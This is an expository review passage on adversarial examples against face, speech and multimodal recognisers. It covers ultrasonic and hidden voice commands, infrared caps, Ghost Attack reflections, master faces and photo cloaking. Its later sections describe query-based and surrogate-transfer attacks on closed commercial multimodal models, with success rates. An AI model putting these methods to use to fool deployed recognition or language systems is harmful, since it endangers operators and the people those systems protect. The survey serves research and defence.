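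Gilmer, Adams and colleagues offer a finer scale in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. If a change is "indistinguishable", people cannot tell the altered input from the original. A "content-preserving" change may be obvious as long as it leaves the content intact. A "non-suspicious" input only has to look real, with no original for comparison. The stickers are content-preserving, and the glasses are meant to be non-suspicious. Only the speech attacks that use masking come close to being indistinguishable.

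### Commands that people cannot understand or hear

In 2016, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues presented hidden voice commands, which sound like noise to people but make a phone carry out an instruction. In one version, they distorted a recorded command until people could no longer make out the words, but preserved the features that a recogniser uses. These commands don't clearly meet the condition about human judgment, because a listener who hears only noise can't give a correct transcription. The noise is also easy to notice, but Gilmer and colleagues say that whether it would arouse more suspicion than a slightly altered recording depends on where the device is.

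Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studies the same situation in pictures. The paper reverses the usual constraint by requiring the change to be at least a certain size and the model to keep its original, correct label. A network trained on small photos of animals and vehicles still labelled every picture correctly after the objects had become unrecognisable coloured noise. A second network, not used to make the pictures, got only 48.5% right. It served as a stand-in for people, and only five people took part in the accompanying pilot, so the size of the gap between people and the model is uncertain. The first network made a mistake only if the right answer to an unrecognisable picture is "cannot tell", which is debatable.

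In DolphinAttack (2017), Zhang, Yan and colleagues moved spoken commands to ultrasonic frequencies, above the roughly 20,000 Hz that people can hear. The attack works because a microphone's output is not exactly proportional to the sound pressure, but also contains a small part proportional to its square. If *m*(*t*) is the command and the strength of an ultrasonic tone cos(ω*t*) follows it, the squared part is

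(1 + *m*(*t*))² · cos²(ω*t*) = ½ (1 + *m*(*t*))² · (1 + cos(2ω*t*))

The device filters out the cos(2ω*t*) term, whose frequency is even higher, leaving ½ + *m*(*t*) + ½ *m*(*t*)², which contains the command at its normal pitch. The recogniser therefore receives speech and transcribes it correctly. People nearby hear nothing, but the fault lies in the microphone, and the natural remedy is a different microphone or filter.

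Signal-processing attacks exploit the hand-written formula that computes a speech recogniser's features. The formula keeps only the energy at each frequency and discards the phase, so very different waveforms can produce the same features. For example, playing the sound within a single frame backwards leaves the energy at every frequency unchanged. In 2019, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues used such operations to make commands sound like noise to people, while commercial recognisers still transcribed them. The attack needed no gradients or knowledge of the networks.

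These attacks count as adversarial examples only if the term covers the whole recogniser and not just its learned part. The learned part is also becoming harder to separate from the rest, because Wav2Vec 2.0 and similar models learn their features directly from the waveform.

### Light, masks and interference at the camera

Whether an attack goes unnoticed depends on who is looking. In *Invisible Mask* (2018), Zhou, Tang and colleagues mounted small infrared lamps under the peak of a cap. People nearby see no light, but the camera records purple spots, which a guard watching the monitor could notice. To dodge recognition, the wearer floods the face with so much infrared light that the software no longer finds the eyes, nose and mouth. This worked every time, but it resembles dazzling the camera more than exploiting a subtle weakness. For impersonation, the researchers optimised the position,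 size and brightness of the spots against FaceNet, which makes this attack an adversarial example in the full sense. Based on a large collection of photos, they report a chance of over 70% of finding a suitable pattern for a pair of people, which is not the same as a 70% success rate with the cap.

Holding a photo or mask up to a camera is a presentation attack, the established term for showing a biometric sensor a fake. The face recogniser may be right that a photo shows the phone's owner, but the check that a live person is present, if the system has one, has failed. A bystander would notice the photo at once, but someone who saw only the camera's picture might make the same mistake as the software. A presentation attack is defined by what the attacker shows the sensor, so adversarial glasses can be both a presentation attack and an adversarial example.

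In October 2026, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, adapted Pepper's Ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion. A tilted pane of glass in front of the camera reflects another person's face from a tablet, so that the camera records both faces at once:

captured picture = (1 − *R*) · attacker's face + *R* · reflected face

*R* is the share of light that the glass reflects, which they put at about 9%. At the strongest setting they tested, the tablet is ten times as bright as the attacker's face, so the two faces contribute almost equally (0.91 and 0.90). The condition about human judgment is hard to apply here, since an even blend of two people has no single correct identity.

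They tested five recognisers with two thresholds, meant to let 5% and 1% of strangers match. The table shows the share of video frames that each recogniser accepted:

| Recogniser | As the reflected person (5%) | As an uninvolved third person (5%) | As the reflected person (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.47% | 0.08% | 0% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 0% | 5.52% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 0% | 7.26% |
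| VGG-Face | 6.07% | 20.35% | 2.84% |
| ArcFace | 6.73% | 25.34% | 0% |

The paper's highest reported acceptance rate, 32.75% for ArcFace, consists mostly of matches with people uninvolved in the attack. At the looser threshold, about 5% of strangers would match without any equipment, so a rate of 6% or 7% is a small gain. The results for AdaFace and buffalo_l at the stricter threshold are better evidence that the reflection can help an impersonator.

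Fitzsimmons and Czajka also report that three presentation-attack detectors accepted 80% to 96% of the strongly altered frames as live. But the "attacker" in these tests was a photo on a laptop screen, which is itself a classic presentation attack. The detectors accepted 90% to 95% of those photos even without the reflection, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the reflection would get past a working detector.

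In July, the same researchers had used a radio signal to interfere with a phone camera's electronics, which produced coloured vertical stripes in its picture (*Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, 2026). They chose the signal for how visibly it disrupted the picture and did not optimise it against any recogniser. They place the attack outside the standard definition of presentation attacks.

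The effect of the interference still depended greatly on the learned model. With a threshold that lets one stranger in a thousand match, two recent face recognisers never rejected the right person, with or without interference. Interference raised the false rejection rate from 0% to 22% for a commercial product, and from 0.66% to 100% for a recogniser built on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. These rates come from comparing frames within the same clip, whereas a door lock or phone would compare a disturbed picture with a clean stored one.

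### Faces that match many people, and words on objects

A master face is an artificial face designed to match as many people as possible. It is not made by altering an original, so there is no change to notice. Any match threshold allows some false matches, and the attacker looks for the face that produces the most. Several studies had found that master faces did no better than random strangers' faces against modern recognisers. In August 2026, Paik, Kim and colleagues showed in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* that master faces can do better if the attacker has paid access to the same commercial recognition service that the target uses.

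Within 5 to 30 attempts, their faces succeeded up to 9.5 times as often as random strangers' faces would. The absolute risk is still low. At a threshold that lets one stranger in 100,000 match, 30 strangers would have a combined chance of about 0.03%, and a 9.5-fold increase raises that to less than 0.3%. An attacker who can try many accounts might still find this worthwhile.

A written label can also mislead an image model. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, and their model CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The note is easy to see, and people can still tell that the object is an apple. CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions, and the words in a picture are often a good guide to its caption, so it is unclear whether the model is at fault for relying on them. The labelled apple still seems to be an adversarial example, even though the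 attack required no optimisation, because someone altered the input on purpose and the model gave an answer that people would reject.

### Photos altered to corrupt a future database

All the attacks so far happen at test time, when a finished system receives an input. Photo cloaking instead targets the data a company collects. With Fawkes, a tool that Shan, Wenger and colleagues released in 2020, people slightly alter their photos before posting them online, which moves each photo's vector towards another person's. If a company later collects these photos to train a recogniser or fill its database, it links the person's name to the wrong vectors, and a new, unaltered photo of the person should no longer match. Cloaking is therefore a form of poisoning, even though a cloaked photo can meet all three conditions.

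Cloaking is much harder to sustain than wearing adversarial glasses because a posted photo has to fool every system that anyone might later build from it, not just the system in use that day. The photo's owner also can't update copies that others have already saved. The developers of Fawkes, a cloaking tool, originally reported over 95% protection. In January 2021, about half a year after its release, they announced that a change to Microsoft's recognition service had weakened the tool, and released a new version.

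Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, later that year. They found that a company can keep the cloaked photos until newer recognition models make the cloaks ineffective. It can also use the public cloaking tools to train a model that withstands them. Cloaking may therefore delay recognition, but no one can guarantee how long the delay will last.

### Do attackers need an unnoticeable change?

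Most research on defences assumes an attacker who receives a random input and may only change it slightly. Gilmer and colleagues argue that this has little to do with security. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Attackers choose whatever achieves their goal most easily, and accept a restriction only when the situation forces it on them.
2. An indistinguishable change is necessary only if the attacker has to start from a given original and any visible difference from it would make the attack fail.
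3. A search for real products, services or systems where this holds found no convincing case.
4. Research on small changes therefore needs either a more realistic attacker or a motive other than security.

The third step rests on examples. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that detects copyrighted video, but the viewers are accomplices and will put up with odd cropping. Spammers can compose a picture from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can show it anything. The researchers call these scenarios sketches, and their failure to find a counterexample in 2018 cannot rule out that one exists or will appear.

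An attacker may not need to change the input. If a classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary pictures, someone who submits 20 unrelated ones has about a 64% chance of getting at least one error. Gilmer and colleagues call this the "test set attack". Many defences against small perturbations increase errors on ordinary pictures, which makes this attack easier.

The researchers accept that a subtle change gives the attacker plausible deniability and can stay in place longer, but they regard subtlety as an advantage, not a requirement. An attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a more visible one. A large change can also be deniable if it has an innocent explanation, as glasses and graffiti do.

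Attackers have a stronger reason for restraint when people are watching. Gilmer and colleagues describe guards who check that everyone entering a building shows their face, while software looks for banned people. The attackers must look normal, but the guards don't know what each banned person looks like, so nobody compares the disguise with the person's usual face. If the attacker has to pass as a particular person, a good prosthetic mask that fools both the guard and the software would be better than glasses that fool only the software.

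Attacks on voice assistants come closest to a counterexample. In 2018 the researchers thought such an attack was interesting only if somebody was listening and the assistant did not confirm the command aloud. That situation is more plausible with assistants that process other people's recordings and can send emails, like those in the AudioHijack study. Even then, the attacker can usually choose the recording, so it only has to sound normal.

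Small changes can also serve as a minimal test of reliability. If a change is too small to affect the right label, researchers can score a model without asking people to label every altered picture, and a model that fails has clearly made a mistake. Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, had helped introduce the test as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones, but the paper reports that this has not happened. The leading defence for handwritten digits withstood small changes to every pixel, but its accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers altered only the background and left the digit legible. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle caused an error after a median of six attempts.

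Goodfellow has a reservation about the test set attack, however, because the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. Gradient-based attacks find errors of this kind, which makes them dangerous even if the inputs they find would almost never occur by chance.

The argument convincingly shows that resisting small changes does not make a system secure. Small changes are still useful as a minimal test, because a model that fails on a barely altered picture is unreliable whatever real attackers do. The argument also does not apply to most of the physical attacks on faces and signs, which already allow large, visible changes.

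### Do adversarial images also sway people?

Researchers usually assume that people still judge adversarial examples correctly. Elsayed and colleagues tested this by showing pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that cut off further visual processing. Participants chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers had optimised the perturbations on ten networks together, after adding a layer that imitates the eye's blurring. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels out of 255. People could see these changes, but anyone with time to look still saw the same animal.

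A noisier picture would cause more errors anyway, so the researchers also showed pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They picked the answer favoured by the perturbation significantly more often than chance. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the main test, the adversarial version raised the error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the version whose perturbation was upside down.

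Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels. In three online experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants saw two versions of the same picture and chose, for instance, the more cat-like one, sometimes when neither showed a cat. They picked the same version as the networks about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. In one experiment, with changes of only two levels, they did so in 52% of trials, whereas a network not used to make the pictures did so in 85.3%. People rarely mislabelled a single altered picture, even with the largest changes. The bias is real, but it appears mainly when the obvious content of the picture does not help people answer the question.

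People and networks appeared to agree much more in an experiment with a different kind of image. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects, and asked them to guess the label. Choosing between that label and a random alternative, they were right 74% of the time. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants did better than chance.

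Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that a participant could count towards that 88% by agreeing with the network on only two of the 48 images. Average agreement was about 10%, compared with 2% by chance. They repeated the test on ten of the images with four labels each. With random alternatives, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives shared an obvious feature with the image, such as an orange curve that could suggest a volcano or a lighter, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. Most of the original agreement therefore seems to reflect sensible guessing from colours and shapes.

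The perturbations that affect people most are those made with adversarially trained networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people altered animal photos for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine categories. Perturbations from an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. With perturbations of the same Euclidean length from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers targeted a particular wrong animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

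Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations small, but their Euclidean length of 30 corresponds to about 20 levels per colour value if spread evenly over the picture. That is about twelve times the average distortion in the photos that Szegedy and colleagues altered in 2013. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference. If most people see a cat in what used to be a photo of a dog, it is unclear whether they have been fooled or the picture now partly shows a cat. If a network also labels it a cat, its label would match what people see, and the picture would no longer be an adversarial example for that network.

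## Why three different recognisers share the weakness

Glasses, stickers and altered recordings all fool neural networks that learned from examples. This suggests that the three attacks share one cause, which lies in how the models learn rather than in whether they imitate sight or hearing. The gradient gives the attacker a direction in which to change the input, but it does not explain why such a small change is enough, so it cannot be the whole cause.

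### Small changes that add up

After Szegedy's team published the first adversarial images, some researchers suspected that deep networks were too nonlinear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that they are too linear. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker changes every value by ε, up or down, whichever moves the score in the harmful direction. The score then moves by

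ε · *m* · *n*

where *n* is the number of input values and *m* the average size of a weight. No single value changes by more than ε, however large the input is, but the effect on the score grows with *n*.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose the weights average 0.01 in size and each value changes by 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale, in whichever direction lowers the score. The score then falls by about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds for the correct label, a model that was 99% sure of the label would now give it only 21%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by about 0.015, so the direction of a perturbation matters much more than its size.

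One second of audio usually has 16,000 samples, so under the same assumptions each sample would have to change about nine times as much as a pixel value to change the score by the same amount. Glasses that cover 6.5% of the picture affect about 9,800 values, and each would have to change by about 15 levels out of 255.

These figures illustrate the principle but do not predict how hard each attack is. The calculation uses the same average weight for every input size, but each pixel may count for less in a finer picture of the same object, because the same information is spread over more pixels. It also ignores the formula that turns sound into features and the extra words an attacker usually has to change in a longer recording. Above all, a real network is linear only over short distances.

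Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea with the "fast" attack, which takes one step along the gradient. They changed each pixel of handwritten digits by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves the digits readable. A single-layer classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong and a deep network got 89.4% wrong, so the weakness does not require a deep network. They also tried a strongly nonlinear network whose units respond only to inputs near a stored pattern. It got 55.4% wrong, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%. Such networks are hard to train and do not generalise well. The researchers therefore see a conflict between making models easy to train and making them resistant to attack.

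Linearity cannot fully explain the weakness, though. If a score were perfectly linear, one step would do as much damage as many small ones. But in Kurakin's tests on image files, many small steps did far more damage than one. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) also point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that less linear models have not generally proved more robust.

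### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues look for the cause in the training data. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it will use any pattern that helps to predict the label, whether or not the pattern means anything to people. They call any number that one can compute from an input a feature, for example how furry the animal in a picture is. With two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

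E[ *y* · *f*(*x*) ] > 0

It is robust if this still holds after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation for each input:

E[ min *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] > 0, with the minimum over all permitted δ

A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but non-robust. An attacker can make it point to the wrong label with a change that people barely notice.

To find out whether such features exist in ordinary photos, the researchers built a training set that looks mislabelled. They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, and picked a new label for each photo. They altered each photo slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it the new label, then stored it under that label. A photo that still plainly showed a dog might now be labelled a frog. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photos with their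 correct labels. They did the same with nine groups of animals from ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photos, labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photos, one fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If every dog in the training set is labelled "frog", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs frogs. The 43.7% accuracy in the last row, when guessing would give 10%, means that the network learned largely from the perturbations and that what it learned also holds for ordinary photos.

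In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the photos to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network (one trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels). A new network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt photos was 48.2% accurate under a weak attack, compared with 4.5% for one trained on the originals. Under an attack twice as strong, their accuracies fell to 21.9% and 0%. The choice of training data alone can therefore make a network considerably more robust, though the adversarially trained network still reached 70.9% under the stronger attack.

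In a published reply, Gabriel Goh found that with random labels, a little information about the new label also leaks into the robust features. This leak can't explain the result with fixed labels, where the visible features point to the wrong answer. In another reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn anything useful, so not every attack relies on features that generalise. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of parameters.

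Other papers question what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of meaningful things, such as a cat's whiskers, so they are less strange than they seem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Despite these objections, the experiment with mislabelled photos still shows that perturbations can carry real information about a class, though it does not show how many attacks work this way.

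A network may also be vulnerable because of how it stores what it has learned. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the observation that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts must overlap and a change aimed at one also affects others. In artificial tasks where the researchers controlled the overlap, the overlap alone was enough to make a network vulnerable.

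### Geometric explanations

Another group of explanations rests on the geometry of the input space. In a space with very many dimensions, almost every point in a region that fills less than half the space lies near the region's edge. If pictures were spread evenly over all possible combinations of pixel values, a small change would move nearly any of them out of its class. Shafahi and colleagues proved a version of this for pictures that are spread unevenly, provided that those in a class are not too concentrated. Their result predicts that even a perfect classifier is vulnerable, and that vulnerability increases with input size.

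Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested both the prediction and the assumption behind it. They scaled the same seed photos, food photos and AI-generated pictures to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and attacked 192 networks. Attacks got easier as the images got larger. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change needed for a 90% success rate fell about sixfold on food and more than twentyfold on generated pictures.

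However, the assumption failed, because each class occupied a tiny part of the space, and that part shrank as the pictures got larger. With the measured values, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of success is below zero. Any probability meets that bound, so the proof does not explain why the prediction was right.

The same figures also show that the linear calculation is far from accurate for real networks. The largest pictures have 39 times as many values as the smallest, so with constant weights each value would need to change only 1/39 as much. The typical change per value fell by a factor of only about 2.4 for food pictures and 5 for generated ones, and the total Euclidean length of the perturbation grew. Larger pictures are easier to attack in the sense that each pixel changes less, and the change per pixel is also what people are likely to notice.

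Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016 that the boundary between two classes lies close to the data in directions where the training pictures hardly vary, because nothing in training pushes it away. They regarded this as a form of overfitting, or learning chance features of the training set, so standard methods against overfitting should help. The experiment with mislabelled photos counts against the overfitting explanation, because what the network learned from the perturbations also worked on new photos.

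Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network assigned the class with 90% confidence. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the samples for a class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas real photos of a class vary in only 10 to 20. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any picture, including pictures of other things.

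This account predicts that in more robust networks these sets have fewer dimensions and lie further from a random input. Both predictions held across 18 networks. In the most robust ones, the sets had about 250 dimensions, still far above the figure for real photos. However, the two measurements are not independent, which weakens the support for the account. If the search moves only a short way from the noise, its end points will be almost as varied as the noise, so the measured number of dimensions will be high. Adversarial training might also shrink the sets and improve robustness without one causing the other.

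Salvatore and colleagues write that researchers have reached no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (July 2026) still lists linearity, non-robust features and geometry as possible explanations, and investigates another possible source inside the network's layers. The explanations are partly compatible. For example, a non-robust feature may be a direction along which many small changes add up.

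### Evidence from faces and speech

The experiments behind these explanations used digits, animals, vehicles, seeds, food and generated pictures, but did not test face recognisers. Face recognition networks take the same kind of input as object classifiers and have similar layers, so the results may well apply to them too. The attacks on faces are consistent with this but don't prove it. In image files, ten pairs of glasses were enough to let most of a large group of people avoid recognition. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation predicts this, because it holds that the direction of the change matters more than the original picture. The non-robust features explanation also predicts it if many faces share the same features, since one pattern should then work for many wearers. A more direct test would be to repeat the mislabelling experiment with people as the labels, and check whether a network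 trained on the altered portraits can recognise those people in ordinary photos.

Carlini and Wagner tested the linear explanation on speech with their one-step attack. The loss fell at first but then levelled off, so they concluded that linearity does not hold for audio.

The comparison with images is uneven because the error rates that Goodfellow and colleagues reported count any wrong label as a success, whereas Carlini and Wagner wanted one exact sentence. When they accepted any wrong transcription, a single-step attack worked on speech too, though optimisation needed less distortion. Kurakin's image tests showed the same pattern. The early drop in the loss also suggests that the recogniser behaves roughly linearly near the original recording, but not as far away as the target sentence.

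In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made a rare comparison of sight and hearing using the same method. They generated inputs that produce the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a real picture or recording, and asked people to identify them. According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the study covered more than a dozen vision networks and two hearing networks that had learned to recognise 793 words. People could still partly recognise inputs matched to early layers of the vision networks, but images and sounds matched to deep layers were little more than noise to them. Adversarial training helped more than the other remedies tested, but it did not eliminate the gap between people and networks.

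These inputs differ enormously from the original while the network's response stays the same, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The hearing networks also recognised only single words and did not transcribe sentences. Still, the study is good evidence that both vision and hearing networks learn to treat things as equivalent that people find completely different.

### What the differences between the recognisers imply

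A speech recogniser has far more possible outputs than an image classifier, which particularly affects the geometric explanation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also proved, under assumptions like those of Shafahi's theorem, that a targeted attack, which aims for one particular label, needs almost no more distortion than an untargeted one when the input is very large. In their experiments on images, the extra distortion shrank as the images got larger. But the proof requires every label to keep at least a fixed share of the space of possible inputs. Transcriptions cannot meet this condition, because each additional letter multiplies the number of possible texts and so shrinks their average share. If the text gets longer in proportion to the recording, the extra distortion in their formula no longer disappears. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect targeted attacks on speech to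 become as easy as untargeted ones.

Speech recognition also differs in its use of the feature formula and of recurrent networks, which process sound frame by frame and carry information forward. Both may make a one-step attack harder. But the formula is not the source of the weakness, because attackers have also made Wav2Vec 2.0, which does not use the formula, output chosen sentences. Signal-processing attacks are an exception, since they would work even if the learned part of the system had no weakness.

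A common cause less easily explains why attacks on images often transfer to other models while targeted attacks on speech mostly do not. If different networks trained on similar data learn the same non-robust features, speech attacks ought to transfer too. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) reports that they do transfer between models pretrained on unlabelled recordings, and attributes this to a greater overlap in learned features. On that view, image and speech recognisers are vulnerable for the same reason but differ in how much learned features overlap between models.

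Small changes can add up in a face recogniser whether it chooses from a list of people or compares two faces against a match threshold. To choose from a list, the recogniser multiplies the numbers in a face's vector by a set of learned weights for each person and adds up the results. To compare two faces, it scales both vectors to the same length, then does the same sum with the other face's stored vector in place of the weights. The threshold determines how far the attacker has to move the score.

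Salvatore and colleagues' work on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, suggests that a strict threshold does not exclude meaningless inputs. They required a similarity of 0.6 to a text such as "a photo of a bedroom", although real pictures reach only about 0.3 for simple descriptions. Their gradient search still found pictures that met the threshold, which looked like noise and varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. Using a string of random letters as the text gave the same result. Face recognisers compare faces with faces and learn from different data, so these findings only hint at how they behave.

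Attacks that use visible objects may need an additional explanation, because all the accounts above were developed mainly for faint changes across a whole input. Brown's team attributed the effect of their "toaster" patch to training on photos with only one label each, which teaches the classifier to respond to whatever stands out most. This is also a consequence of training, but it differs from relying on patterns that people cannot see. "How the models learn" can therefore plausibly explain all three attacks only if it includes several mechanisms.

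### Larger and multimodal models

Training on much more data has not removed the weakness. Whisper was trained on a very large and varied collection of recordings and handles unfamiliar accents and noise well, but *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) warns that this may not protect it from adversarial examples. The short sound that later stopped Whisper from transcribing speech confirmed this. CLIP, which was trained on captions instead of a fixed list of labels, has the same weakness as older classifiers, so fixed labels cannot be the cause either.

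Multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, often use CLIP or a similar network to process the picture first. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) found that strong attacks reduced such a model's performance to almost nothing. The weakness came mainly from the image network.

They then tried adversarial training on the combined model. With the ordinary image network, this made the model's answers worse on both altered and unaltered pictures. It helped only after they replaced the image network with one already trained on a large scale with adversarial pictures and captions. Their experiments used LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. The result still supports the view that the weakness arises when a network first learns to represent its input, and that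 adding a capable language model afterwards does not repair it.

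## Attacking a system whose inside is unknown

Companies normally keep the parameters of their commercial recognisers secret, so an outsider cannot compute the gradient that most of the attacks described so far need. The outsider can instead estimate the gradient from the system's answers, or use the gradient of a surrogate model and hope that the resulting attack also works on the real system.

### Learning from the system's answers

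If the system returns a confidence score, an attacker can raise one input value slightly, then lower it, and compare the results. This gives the slope of the loss for that value:

slope ≈ (loss(*x* + *h* · *e*) − loss(*x* − *h* · *e*)) / 2*h*

Here *e* changes only one value, and *h* is a small step. For a colour picture with 150,528 values, one gradient takes 301,056 queries, and the attack needs a new gradient after every step. Practical methods use fewer queries by changing many values at once at random, then either keeping the changes that help or averaging over many such trials.

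A system that returns only its final answer reveals less than one that also returns scores, because a small change to the input usually leaves the answer unchanged. The attacker can instead start with an input that already produces the desired wrong answer, such as a photo of the target object, and move it towards the original as long as the answer stays wrong. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names Square Attack as a method that uses scores and Boundary Attack as one that needs only the answers.

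Every query takes time, often costs money, and reaches the operator. A long series of nearly identical inputs from one account stands out in a log, and the operator can cap the number of queries or stop returning scores. But the 2016 attack on Face++ showed that the cap may have to be very low. Some systems also reveal little to outsiders. A car, for example, does not normally show passers-by its confidence score for a sign.

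### Building the attack on a surrogate

If the attacker uses a surrogate, the target's operator may see nothing until the finished input arrives. This approach takes computing time instead of queries, and the input may fool only the surrogate. Some attackers combine surrogates with queries, for example by training the surrogate on the target's outputs. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) uses a limited number of queries to find which parts of a picture affect the target's output, then optimises entirely on surrogates.

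Whether an attack transfers depends largely on how similar the gradients of the two models are. If the attacker moves the input a short distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, then

change in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖*g*‖ · cos θ

where *g* is the target's gradient and θ the angle between the two gradients. In a white-box attack the cosine is 1. With a cosine of 0.1, the attacker needs a perturbation ten times as large for the same effect. That is still far better than guessing, because a random direction in a picture of 150,528 values typically has a cosine of about 0.0026. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, cite earlier work that names both quantities, the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's, and adds how much the surrogate's loss varies.

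The formula also shows why attackers use an ensemble of several surrogates. Suppose each model's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and a unique part of length 3, which is at right angles to the shared part and to every other model's unique part. Any two models then have a cosine of 0.1. Averaging the gradients of five surrogates keeps the shared part but shrinks the unique parts, which raises the cosine with an unknown sixth model to 0.19. Each additional surrogate raises the cosine by less, and in this example it can never exceed 0.32.

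Defenders cannot test a system against every surrogate an attacker might use. Cox and Bunzel suggest testing against at least one surrogate that represents inputs much as the system does and at least one that represents them differently. This seems sensible, but they did not test the procedure.

### Images, from classifiers to multimodal models

Researchers have known since 2013 that adversarial images transfer between networks with different architectures and training data. Getting a particular wrong answer to transfer was harder, as the "toaster" patch and the stop sign altered to be recognized as a person showed.

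In attacks on multimodal language models, the target is usually a second picture instead of a label. The attacker changes a photo until surrogates such as CLIP give it nearly the same vector as the target picture, then asks a commercial model to describe the changed photo. In the most common test, the commercial model also describes the target picture, and another language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating of about 0.5 or more counts as success.

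Nie and colleagues used three public CLIP networks as surrogates and changed pixel values by up to 16 levels out of 255. The average success rate on ten leading models was 77.1%, ranging from 62.3% to 85.7%. Two earlier methods using the same surrogates reached 36.2% and 44.0%, so the improvement came from the optimisation. The earlier methods compared only the surrogates' final outputs, but Nie and colleagues found that the surrogates' last few layers resemble those of other models at least as closely as their final outputs do, and matched the pictures on several of these layers. They also switched off random parts of the surrogates in each round so that the attack could not rely on one network's peculiarities.

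Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used five surrogates. They matched small regions of the two pictures as well as the whole, and varied brightness and colour balance during optimisation. On six commercial models, the attack succeeded in 75.0% of cases. They had chosen some of its settings by trying them on those same models, however, which makes their test on five newer models in August 2026 the fairer one:

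| Model | Best earlier method | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

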